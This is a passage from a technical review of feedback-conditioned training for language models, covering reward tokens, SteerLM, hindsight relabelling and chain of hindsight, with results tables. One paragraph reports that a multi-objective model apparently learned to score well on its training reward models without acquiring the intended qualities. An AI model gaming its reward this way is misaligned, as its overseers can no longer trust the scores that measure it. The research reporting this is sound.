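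In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) ran a comparison with larger models and got clearer results. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online, roughly 6,000 with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. The feedback prefix named the model used in each conversation, and individual answers were not scored. Each GPT-4 conversation also had ten times the weight of a GPT-3.5 one in training. After training, every prompt carried the GPT-4 label.

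Wang and colleagues derive the weights from the KL-penalised objective and assign a higher reward to GPT-4 conversations. In theory the weights should make no difference, because all outputs with the same label have the same reward, which cancels out when the probabilities are normalised. The optimal model under the GPT-4 label therefore just reproduces the GPT-4 conversations. In practice the labels share parameters, and the weights helped a little. The table shows average win rates against older OpenAI models on three benchmarks, as judged by a language model.

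| Training data | Labels | Weights | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | Yes | Yes | 77.3% |
| All conversations | Yes | No | 74.0% |
| All conversations | No | Yes | 60.5% |
| All conversations | No | No | 52.7% |
| GPT-4 conversations only | No | No | 64.5% |

Using labels alone beat keeping only good outputs by an average of 9.5 points. The true margin may be smaller, because the filtered, GPT-4-only run has a reported average of 64.5%, but its three listed scores average 67.9%. Most of the advantage comes from MT-bench, where labels alone scored 52.8% and filtering scored 33.4%.

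This is good evidence that labelled data of lower quality can help. But Wang and colleagues expected even the GPT-3.5 answers to be better than what the base model could write, so they were not bad in the way that a wrong sum or a toxic remark is. Filtering was also at its weakest here, because it threw away more than 90% of the data.

### From one score to several

A single score can't specify whether a user wants a funny answer or a brief one. Lu and colleagues left multiple rewards to future work, and *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023) extended Quark to three. It trained small models to explain their answers, with separate scores for the plausibility, diversity and consistency of the explanations.

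Dong, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) applied the same idea to a general chat model in *SteerLM*. The feedback prefix lists seven scores from 0 to 9, for quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. They first trained a model to predict these scores from human ratings in the Open Assistant dataset, then used it to label that dataset and a larger one without such ratings. Next they ran conditional SFT on both datasets. In a final round, they sampled answers with the quality score set to 9, labelled each answer with its actual scores and trained on the results. For testing, they set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0.

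On 80 test prompts, GPT-4 gave the 43-billion-parameter version of SteerLM a total of 656 points and ChatGPT-3.5 a total of 629. Twelve human annotators also preferred SteerLM, although the confidence intervals overlap. SteerLM's answers were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to long answers.

Dong and colleagues' ablation gives less support for training on bad outputs than OpenChat's does. As a share of ChatGPT's points, SFT on all of Open Assistant scored 79.7% without labels and 96.2% with human labels. Restricting the labelled data to the 3,400 answers with the highest quality rating raised the score to 98.1%. These answers all had the same quality label, so this last run was close to training only on good answers without labels. Adding labels to the mixed data therefore improved the score a lot, and discarding the weaker answers improved it slightly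 more. Dong and colleagues did not test the 3,400 answers without labels.

Adjusting the scores also changes the model's outputs, but only to a limited extent. On 100 prompts written to provoke offensive replies, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased measured toxicity from 0.063 to 0.104, on a scale that runs to 1. The humour setting had more visible effects. When asked for a joke, the model told one at setting 9 but replied that it didn't know any at 6 or below.

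*HelpSteer* (2023) applied SteerLM to Llama 2 70B, using scores from 0 to 4. The chat model that NVIDIA released scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-bench in November 2023, the highest at the time for a model trained on open data and licensed for commercial use. But in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and produced text with very high perplexity. The original may not have this problem because, unlike the reimplementation, it trained mainly on existing dialogues rather than on the model's own samples.

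NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges a related weakness in SteerLM, which is that the original training doesn't explicitly force an answer to match the requested scores. The revised method, SteerLM 2.0, directly targets the distribution that conditioning should reach in theory, using an ordinary SFT model as the reference and the score predictor to evaluate answers. It samples several answers from the original SteerLM model and uses a KL loss to train the new model towards this target.

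### When the scores conflict

A user who asks for the maximum on every score may be asking for an answer that no model can write. For example, a very cautious reply to a dangerous question is rarely the most informative one. Researchers therefore look for the Pareto front, the set of compromises where no score can improve without another getting worse.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan et al., 2024) puts the scores into the prompt as numbers with one decimal place. The user gives each score a weight, and a formula turns the weights into targets. With $N$ scores, the target for any score with a weight of at least $1/N$ is its highest value in the training data. For a smaller weight $w$, the target lies a fraction $Nw$ of the way from the lowest value to the highest. For example, weights of 80% for harmlessness and 20% for helpfulness set the harmlessness target to its maximum and the helpfulness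 target to 40% of the way up its range. This worked better than using 80% and 20% directly as positions in the two ranges.

Answers that score well on everything are rare in existing data, so after a first round of conditional SFT, Yang and colleagues had the model generate 20,000 new answers with target scores near the Pareto front. They then discarded any answer that fell below a threshold on every score. The full method therefore combines conditioning with filtering, although conditioning on the unfiltered data alone already gave a good range of trade-offs between scores.

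With Llama 2 7B, Rewards-in-Context achieved better trade-offs between scores than two reinforcement learning methods, on both chat and summarisation. The first method trains a separate model for each weighting of the scores and took 1,477 GPU hours. The second, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per score, averages their parameters, and took 623 GPU hours. Rewards-in-Context took 153 GPU hours in total, including 54 for the first round.

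The advantage has not lasted. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the user's weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train the model with PPO on the weighted sum of the scores. During training, a second algorithm keeps shifting the mix of weights towards those the model currently handles worst. This is not strictly feedback conditioning, because the prefix describes what the user wants rather than how a judge rated an output. In the same test, the method took 9 GPU hours, compared with 20 for Rewards-in-Context and 19 for Rewarded Soups, and it gave better compromises than Rewards-in-Context throughout.

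Lee and colleagues also scored the finished answers with reward models not used in training. Their own method stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply. They conclude that Rewards-in-Context had learned to score well on the reward models used in its training without learning the qualities those models were meant to measure.

### Reward tokens in current training

Reward tokens have not become the usual way to train chat models. NVIDIA credited RLHF with most of the best chat models in its guide to version 24.09 of the NeMo toolkit, though it still documented SteerLM 2.0 in the guide to version 25.02. Lee and colleagues describe direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as typical of current practice. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers, while GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score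 above the group's average. Recent work adds reward labels to both methods.

*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) gets two DPO training examples from each pair of answers by putting a target score $g$ in the prompt. The preferred answer is the one whose score $r(x,y)$ is closer to the target, as measured by $-(g-r(x,y))^2$. If two answers score 8 and 5, the first is preferred when the target is 8 and the second when it is 5. The second example teaches the model what an answer that scores 5 looks like.

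Reward tokens can also make the attempts in a GRPO group more varied. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all of them fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the group. This often happens after SFT on perfect examples, which makes a model's attempts nearly identical. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) first fine-tunes a model on successes and failures, marked with a high or a low reward token. During GRPO, it picks one of the two tokens at random for each attempt, so that most groups contain both good and bad attempts. If a fraction $p$ of attempts get the high token, and the success rates under the two tokens differ by $d$, the variance of the rewards is at least $p(1-p)d^2$. After training, the prompt always contains the high token.

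They tested the method on tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns of conversation.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens during GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | No | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes | Yes | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Successes and failures, with tokens | No | 73.75% | 46.25% |
| Successes and failures, with tokens | Yes | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Most of the gain came from the fine-tuning data, before the tokens were used in GRPO. This directly supports keeping bad outputs, at least to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, though they may have helped partly by adding data. The percentages imply a test set of only 80 tasks, so using the tokens during GRPO helped Qwen complete nine more tasks and Llama two more.

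Reward labels are more central in robotics. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Its training method, RECAP, brings back the value function that Quark had removed. As *ExToken* (2026) explains, the value function estimates each action's advantage, or how much better it is than the robot's usual behaviour in the same situation. A label then marks the advantage as high or low, and the model learns to act both with and without the label. Because the advantage estimates an average outcome, it should be less sensitive to luck than the return from a single attempt. Other researchers have since reproduced RECAP, and *RePO-VLA* (2026) compared its labelling step with training on deliberate recoveries from failure but did not find either better overall.

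Training $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ also required deciding how strongly the label should affect the robot. Earlier work called any positive advantage good and amplified the label's effect when running the model, but too much amplification can make movements aggressive. For $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, it proved easier to adjust the threshold for a good label during training. Lu and colleagues similarly made the top token more selective by adding quantiles.

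## How does relabelling instructions turn failed attempts into training data?

When an output doesn't satisfy its instruction, a trainer can keep the output and change the instruction. Zhang and colleagues brought this idea to language models in 2023 as hindsight instruction relabelling (HIR). HIR beat good-only filtering by an average of 11.5 percentage points on 12 reasoning tasks, but their experiments don't establish that relabelling caused the improvement. More recent methods replace the failed instruction with a useful task that the attempt did complete, and the evidence for using failures is stronger for these methods.

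### The instruction as a goal

HIR treats an instruction as a goal and the language model as a policy for reaching it. The state is the question and the tokens written so far, and each new token is an action. This framing let Zhang and colleagues borrow from hindsight experience replay, which stores a failed attempt as a success at reaching the outcome it actually produced.

Training alternates between two phases. In the sampling phase, the model answers a batch of training questions with the instruction to give a correct answer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so its attempts vary. In the relabelling phase, a script changes "correct" to "wrong" in the instructions for failed attempts. The model then trains on all the answers, and the next round starts from the improved model.

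The script chooses between only two instructions, so this form of HIR is feedback conditioning with the good or bad label written as a sentence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reward model could supply finer labels, such as "give me an answer that ranks about 75% in training data". Labels like this would be equivalent to Quark's reward tokens, but written in words.

HIR also trains on parts of responses. It cuts a response at a random point, gives the model everything before the cut, and trains it to write the rest under an instruction that fits how the rest turned out. In principle, this allows separate feedback on each sentence or paragraph. But a script that checks only the final answer will give every part of a response the same instruction.

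### What the loss adds

The full loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervise}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}},$$

with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.001$ in the experiments. The first part is ordinary supervised training with label smoothing of 0.2. Smoothing moves a fifth of the target probability from the token that actually came next to the rest of the vocabulary, which discourages the model from becoming too certain. The entropy term is a sum of $p\log p$ over output probabilities. It is lowest when the probability is spread widely, so it keeps the model's attempts varied in later rounds.

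The contrastive term compares the examples in a training batch. If example $k$ has question $x_k$, instruction $c_k$ and output $y_k$, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}=-\sum_i\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i,c_i)}{\sum_k\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_k,c_k)}.$$

This loss term penalises a model for ignoring the instruction. Suppose a batch contains two answers to the same question, (A) with the "correct" instruction and (B) with the "wrong" one. A model that ignores the instruction gives (A) the same probability under both, so the fraction for (A) is one half and its loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the model instead gives (A) a probability of 0.9 under "correct" and 0.1 under "wrong", the loss falls to 0.11.

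It can also directly train the model not to give wrong answers after the "correct" instruction, much as unlikelihood training would. The denominator for (B) includes the probability of (B) under that instruction, so training can reduce the loss by lowering that probability. In conditional SFT, wrong answers affect what the model writes after "correct" only through shared parameters.

### Results on 12 reasoning tasks

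Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 tasks from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. Ten were multiple choice, such as tracking who holds which ball after a series of swaps, and two required the model to write its own answer. They trained FLAN-T5-large, an instruction-tuned Google model, on one task at a time, using 80% of the questions for training and 20% for testing.

Their filtering baseline, Final-Answer RL, is online good-only filtering that uses an answer key to judge outputs. PPO received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also ran SFT on the answer key for reference. The table shows accuracy in percent, with averages calculated from their results for each task.

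| | Untrained | PPO | Filtering | HIR | SFT on answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking five swapped objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Naming geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Average of the other nine | 32.2 | 42.6 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 26.8 | 34.7 | 56.2 | 67.7 | 64.1 |

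The comparison with PPO provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings on one task and used the best one for all 12 tasks. According to their listed settings, they also trained only two of the model's layers.

Filtering is the more useful comparison, and about three quarters of HIR's advantage over it comes from the first three rows. On the other nine tasks, HIR's average advantage is 4 points, and it is ahead on six, level on two and behind on one.

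The results on the two tracking tasks are also the strangest. Guessing would score 20% with five objects and 14% with seven, and only HIR did better than that. Even SFT on the correct answers, which had more information than HIR, did not. When Zhang and colleagues applied HIR to the smaller FLAN-T5-base, it scored 36.8% with five objects and 68.3% with seven. The smaller model thus did better on the harder task than on the easier one, and it also beat the larger model on the harder task. This looks more like training runs that only sometimes succeed than like a steady benefit. The results give one figure per task without error bars, so they don't show how often a run succeeds.

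### Did the relabelling cause the gain?

The filtering baseline used the same code and settings as HIR, including label smoothing, the entropy term and the contrastive term, so HIR's advantage can't come just from the extra terms in its loss. But the contrastive term does less after filtering. All the remaining examples have the same instruction, so it can contrast one question with another but not a correct answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues' ablations don't include HIR without the contrastive term, so we can't separate its effect from that of the new instructions.

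They did remove the other components one at a time on three tasks. The last row repeats the filtering results for comparison.

| | Geometric shapes | Tracking three objects | Logical deduction, three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIR | 90.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Without partial answers | 86.1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Without the entropy term | 47.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
| Without label smoothing | 84.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 |
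| Filtering | 66.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |

Without the entropy term, HIR falls well below filtering on two of the three tasks. Without label smoothing, it scores below the untrained model's 33.3% on logical deduction. These settings matter more than the choice between HIR and filtering. Settings that suit HIR may not suit filtering, so a fair test would tune each method separately.

Filtering also had less data to train on, since it would keep only about one answer in 15 at the start of training on seven swapped objects. The three tasks with the largest gains are among the four on which the untrained model did worst. On the fourth, sorting words alphabetically, HIR and filtering both reached only 3.4%. This pattern fits the claim that failures help most when successes are rare. It would also appear if filtering had too few examples in each round, a shortage that a trainer could fix by sampling more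 answers.

It's unclear what the model could have learned from the wrong answers. The expected outputs in most of these tasks are as short as "(B)", so a wrong answer contains no correct steps to practise. It only rules out one option, which is very little information when there are seven.

A later version of the paper contains better evidence for relabelling. On an object-counting task, Zhang and colleagues changed the new instruction to "Give me a wrong answer that can be corrected by [plus/minus] [a number]". Accuracy rose from 65% to 92%, while SFT on the correct answers had reached 70%. Both methods provided the same information, since the right count can be worked out from a wrong count and its correction, but the model learned more when the training data included its own mistakes. This is only one task, and the two training procedures differ in other ways, but the result suggests that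 a label describing the error is much more useful than one that only marks the answer as wrong.

### A new task instead of a verdict

A more informative relabel describes a different task that the attempt did complete. If an agent fails to find a hotel under $100 but correctly lists the prices of seven hotels, the same steps are a good response to a request to compare hotel prices.

HIR's two instructions keep the question the same and label each answer as good or bad. If each bad output is instead paired with a new task that it completes correctly, every example becomes a good one, so the trainer no longer needs a feedback prefix. The method is then closer to good-only filtering on a larger set of tasks.

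Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, studied a case where the relabelling is always accurate. They used ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Their model writes the rule as a Python program. Running a wrong program on the input grids produces different output grids, and the program is by definition a correct solution to the puzzle that pairs the same inputs with those outputs.

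They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on up to 50 programs per puzzle, selected in different ways, and measured how many of the 400 training puzzles it could then solve with 3,000 attempts at each.

| Fine-tuning examples | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Correct programs only | 34.7% |
| Random programs, relabelled | 32.4% |
| The 50 most accurate programs, relabelled | 34.3% |
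| The 25 most and 25 least accurate, relabelled | 36.5% |

The model trained on the best mixture solved about seven more puzzles than the one trained with filtering, and the model trained on the random selection solved about nine fewer. So training on failures, even perfectly labelled ones, can work less well than training on successes alone, and the trainer has to choose the failures well. The best mixture's advantage may be slightly inflated, because Pourcel and colleagues picked it using the same puzzles.

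### Agents that use websites and tools

Failures are common and expensive when an agent's task has many steps. In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts at tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites for testing agents. One language model classified each failure, summarised what the agent had achieved and wrote a request that the attempt would satisfy. A different model then checked whether the attempt satisfied the new request. The process accepted 71.5% of the failures and cost about $3.

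The table shows the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B on 200 tasks that were not used to collect the data.

| Fine-tuning data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Failures marked "the following attempt failed" | 14.5% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Successes, and failures with random goals | 20.4% |
| Successes, and failures with fitting goals | 24.0% |
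| The same, with DPO added | 26.5% |

Marking failures as failures barely helped, and this run did worse than training on successes alone. However, it may not be a fair test of feedback conditioning. Ding describes the marked data as equal in volume to the failures. If it contained no successes, the model never saw a favourable label in training that it could follow at test time.

The last two rows come close to the ablation that HIR lacked. Here DPO compares one attempt under two goals, rather than two outputs for one prompt, and raises the attempt's probability under the new goal relative to the original one. HIR's contrastive term makes a similar comparison. Removing DPO lowered the score by 2.5 points, but training with relabelled failures still scored 6.2 points higher than training on successes alone. Using random goals also beat training on successes alone, so part of the improvement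 did not come from finding the right goal.

Relabelling in words can introduce errors that running a program can't. Human annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of accepted relabels to be valid, but one of Ding's examples is doubtful. An agent had to list which of a user's open issues on a software project had not changed for 30 days. It found 11 open issues, narrowed them to eight recent ones, and reported that none were out of date. The new request was to list all the user's open issues. Both models approved it, although the agent's final answer mentioned only eight issues and didn't list them. Without the confidence check, the share of invalid relabels rose to 15% and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

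A language model can also rewrite the steps of a failed attempt along with its goal. Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* with a method called ECHO, which stores the rewritten plans in the agent's memory without training the model. In one test, set in a simulated world of rooms and objects, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but had seen a grey star on the way, so ECHO saved directions to the star. ECHO's average reward in this world was 80% higher than that of an agent without memory and 42% higher than the next best method's. When Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of the rewritten plans to follow, it reached the goal with 34. In a second test, where the agent had to question simulated colleagues, a method that stores general reflections on past attempts was slightly more accurate than ECHO.

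Ding also trained a model on ECHO-style rewrites, and it succeeded on 21.6% of the WebArena tasks. This is better than training on successes alone but worse than changing only the goal, possibly because rewriting the steps can introduce new errors.

### Relabelling within reinforcement learning

Relabelled failures can also help reinforcement learning when every attempt in a group fails. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses them for instructions with several requirements, such as a two-paragraph answer entirely in capital letters. If a response has two paragraphs but contains lowercase letters, the method deletes the requirement about capitals and gives the response full reward under the shorter instruction. The response also stays in the training data under the original instruction, with no reward, so the model again trains on one output under two instructions.

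The experiments covered three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. Replaying failures beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all 21 comparisons, scoring 0.5 to 7.3 points higher than the better of two reward schemes. The method selects which failures to replay, at first favouring responses with high entropy and later those that meet more of the requirements. Choosing failures at random gave slightly lower scores in 20 of the 21 cases.

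*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relabels failed attempts by robots that follow written instructions. A vision-language model watches a video of the attempt and describes what the robot did, or reports that nothing meaningful happened. The description becomes the new instruction, and the model scores the other attempts in the same group against it so that GRPO can compare them. Training on the original task continues at the same time. With a real robot arm and 160 practice attempts, success at putting a green container in a bowl rose from 0% to 56%, compared with 22% for GRPO alone.

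Because the robot acted under one instruction and learns under another, the update needs a correction. The exact correction computes the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two instructions at each step so far, then multiplies these ratios together. Over long attempts the product gets close to zero, with a median of about $2\times10^{-12}$, so Xu and colleagues use only the current step's ratio and accept some bias.

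They also tested whether the content of the new instructions matters. On a simulated task of closing a microwave door, their method reached 94% success. When they shuffled the new instructions among groups of attempts but left the rewards unchanged, success fell to 0%. Random rewards also gave little benefit, so the gain didn't come merely from giving the algorithm some variation.

Xu and colleagues also adapted HIR to robots by having the model imitate each relabelled attempt with a contrastive loss. After 20 training steps on another set of simulated tasks, this version succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO alone and 29.1% for their combined method. This fits Eysenbach and colleagues' warning that imitating relabelled attempts doesn't necessarily improve an agent. One likely reason is that imitation rewards the robot for whatever it did, while the combined method also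 rewards it for doing the task the user wants.

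## What does chain of hindsight gain by showing good and bad answers together?

Chain of hindsight joins ranked answers to one prompt into a single training sequence, so the model learns to predict one answer with another in its context. It beat good-only filtering, conditional SFT and RLHF in human comparisons by Liu and colleagues. Later comparisons by other researchers were less favourable, and DPO has since become the more common way to learn from pairs of answers. Training on a failed attempt together with a better one is now used mainly in methods that teach models to correct their own work.

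### Building the sequence

Training starts with a prompt and two or more answers that people have ranked. A program puts them into a randomly chosen template. Liu and colleagues note that people could write the feedback freely, but all the feedback phrases in their study came from templates, so they contained no information about an answer beyond its rank.

Here is a sequence for the train question, with the tokens that carry loss in bold:

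> A train leaves at 14:50 and takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive? Bad: **95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so it arrives at 16:15.** Good: **95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so it arrives at 16:25.**

If $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ of the whole sequence, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i m_i\log\pi_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for tokens in the answers and 0 for all others. The user will supply the prompt and the feedback phrase, so the model doesn't need to learn to write them, and Liu and colleagues say that training on them makes generation worse.

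Their description of the loss is not entirely consistent, because they also say they average it over the last answer in the sequence. If only the last answer counts toward the loss, the wrong answer above is just context, and the model learns to write wrong answers only from sequences that end with one.

The two answers above differ by a single digit. A model could predict almost all of the second by copying the first, without learning to convert minutes to hours. Liu and colleagues saw the same risk in real preference data, where the better and worse replies are often similar, so they hid a random 0 to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. That is at most about two tokens in a 40-token answer, so it discourages copying only a little.

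Chain of hindsight also adds a term that maximises the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, so that the model keeps its general language ability while it trains on a narrow set of tasks. All the baselines have this term too, so it can't explain the differences between methods.

### No bad answer at use

When the model is used, it gets only the positive phrase, with no bad answer to improve on. This would be unfamiliar to a model that had only seen good answers after bad ones. The code Liu and colleagues released avoids this problem by turning each pair into four sequences by default.

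| Sequence | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Good answer alone | The good answer, from the positive phrase |
| Bad answer alone | The bad answer, from the negative phrase |
| Good, then bad | The good answer from the positive phrase, then the bad answer with the good one in view |
| Bad, then good | The bad answer from the negative phrase, then the good answer with the bad one in view |

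If the loss is computed on every answer, the model predicts the good answer three times, but only one of those predictions has the bad answer in context. The other two are the same as in conditional SFT.

The three summaries from earlier show what the bad answer contributes. The reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose that people always prefer A to B and B to C, and that each training pair contains two different summaries. A perfectly trained model that sees B labelled "bad" will always write A, because A is the only summary people prefer to B. If it sees C labelled "bad", it will write A 29% of the time and B 71% of the time. Given only the positive phrase, the model averages over these cases and writes A 52% of the time and B 48% of the time.

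SFT on the preferred summary from each pair has exactly the same target, 52% A and 48% B. So with unlimited data, showing the bad answer in training doesn't help if the prompt leaves it out when the model is used. As with conditional SFT, any advantage over filtering has to come from shared parameters.

### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two kinds of pretrained model, OPT and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Their training data combined three sets of human comparisons: 19,578 pairs of answers from WebGPT, a question-answering project; pairs of conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset; and pairs of summaries from an earlier study of RLHF.

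They tested summarisation on Reddit posts and hired 75 people to compare two summaries at a time for accuracy, coherence and coverage. For dialogue, live chats would have cost too much, so they took existing conversations and replaced each of the assistant's replies with one from the model being tested. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each side won. For summaries, this is averaged over the three criteria.

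| Chain of hindsight against | Chain of hindsight preferred | Other method preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, summaries | 57.5 | 19.9 | 22.6 |
| SFT with unlikelihood loss, summaries | 61.7 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| SFT on good outputs, summaries | 44.0 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| RLHF with PPO, summaries | 45.3 | 30.8 | 24.0 |
| Conditional SFT, summaries | 42.3 | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| SFT on good outputs, dialogue | 39.4 | 19.1 | 41.5 |

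Chain of hindsight won every comparison. It led RLHF by 20 points on coverage but only 7 on accuracy. It also had the best ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. RLHF came second on ROUGE, just ahead of conditional SFT, but in the human ratings conditional SFT came slightly closer to chain of hindsight than RLHF did. Gaps of two or three points between the baselines are therefore probably not meaningful.

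### Which part of the method helped?

The comparison with SFT tests whether bad outputs are useful, but chain of hindsight also adds feedback phrases and joins the answers together. Any of these three differences could have produced its 15.8-point lead on summaries.

Conditional SFT also trains on the feedback phrases and the bad outputs, so chain of hindsight's 12.7-point lead over it is better evidence that joining answers helps than the lead over ordinary SFT. The difference between the two leads suggests that conditional SFT would beat ordinary SFT by only about 3 points. If so, adding labelled bad answers did little until the model saw them alongside good ones. This inference is indirect, since leads based on labellers' preferences between pairs of methods are not necessarily additive.

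The amount of training may matter too. In the released code's default mix, each pair gives the model six answers to predict, compared with two for conditional SFT. If both methods made the same number of passes over the pairs, chain of hindsight trained on three times as many answers. Repeating conditional SFT's single answers until the totals matched would separate this effect from the benefit of showing answers together.

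The wording of the feedback had little effect. A model trained with varied phrases won 15.1% of comparisons against one trained with plain binary labels, lost 10.6%, and tied 74.3%. One would expect this if the phrases only restate the ranking.

Chain of hindsight did better than SFT only in larger models, and slightly worse in small ones. Small models have less capacity to spare for bad answers, and they are generally worse at using examples in their context.

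### Comparisons with DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) appeared in May 2023, three months after chain of hindsight. DPO learns from the same kind of data, but it compares the two answers in the loss instead of placing them in one sequence. For a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

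where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls only if the better answer gains more probability than the worse one, relative to the reference model. A model that made both answers twice as likely would gain nothing. In chain of hindsight, by contrast, the loss falls whenever either answer becomes more likely after its own phrase, and nothing directly penalises a bad answer after the positive phrase. This may be why *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, judges that such prompts are not enough to make a model recognise what people prefer.

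Liu and colleagues' main baselines did not include DPO, even in the 2024 conference version. The most direct independent test is in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023), which fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the HH dialogues and scored the replies with a reward model not used in training. Two further runs added a third reply to each prompt, written by Alpaca (a small instruction-tuned model) or by ChatGPT, and used a different reward model to rank the three.

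| Training replies | Chain of hindsight | SFT on the best reply | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 45.0 | 48.8 | 52.8 |
| With a third reply from Alpaca | 47.2 | 57.7 | 59.3 |
| With a third reply from ChatGPT | 55.6 | 63.8 | 64.1 |

Chain of hindsight came last in all three runs, behind both good-only filtering and DPO, though it beat the untrained model's overall score of 38.9. On the harmlessness prompts, after training on the original pairs, it scored 45.5, below the untrained model's 51.2, while SFT raised the score to 56.0. Training on harmful replies may have affected what the model wrote after the positive phrase.

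These results conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that people preferred chain of hindsight to SFT on the same dataset. Model size probably doesn't explain the conflict, since the two studies used models of about 6 and 7 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues later reported that LLaMA worked better than GPT-J in their own experiments. However, the studies used different judges, and a reward model's scores may not match people's preferences. Chain of hindsight also had the highest score for word overlap with the reference replies on the original pairs, so it had learned to imitate the data in some respects. Neither study is neutral, because each tested its own method against baselines.

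The same paper found that weak replies help when the loss contrasts them with better ones. Its own method, PRO, trains a model to give the best reply in a list a higher probability than the rest, then repeats this for the second-best and so on. With four replies per prompt, adding one from Alpaca and one from the weaker model Curie worked better than adding two from Alpaca. The paper's explanation is that varied bad examples teach the model what to avoid.

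Other comparisons cited as tests of chain of hindsight evaluate simpler, related methods. In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment*, Xue, Wang and Ji (2023) used the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Their "Chain-of-Hindsight" baseline gives every answer its own phrase and never joins two answers, so it is conditional SFT. In comparisons scored by a reward model, DPO beat this baseline by 48.4% to 39.6% on HH dialogues but lost by 46.0% to 50.0% on summaries. DPO tended to produce longer answers, which suited the dialogue data but led to summaries that copied from the post or included made-up information.

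Xue and colleagues also improved on conditional SFT by training the feedback prefix first, with the rest of the model frozen, and then training both together. When the prefix was a set of small adjustments to the model's weights, this method beat DPO by 48.0% to 40.8% on dialogue and 53.9% to 42.3% on summaries. Evaluation with GPT-4 on 128 examples from each dataset gave the same winner. The order of training evidently matters, and conditioning could still compete with DPO at this scale.

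*Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested a version that puts a written judgement before a single answer. They trained on 1,317 judged answers and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model. For DPO, they used pairs of original answers and revisions based on the judgements.

| Starting model | Before training | Conditioned on judgements | DPO |
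|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B, pretrained only | 1.9% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| LLaMA 2 13B, chat version | 81.1% | 36.7% | 83.2% |

Conditioning helped the weak model but badly damaged the stronger chat model. The chat model had not written the training answers, so training on them may have replaced its own better way of answering. Another method, which trained the chat model to write every answer and then its judgement, caused a similar drop, to 33.2%. This suggests that the main problem was imitating the answers, whether or not a judgement came first.

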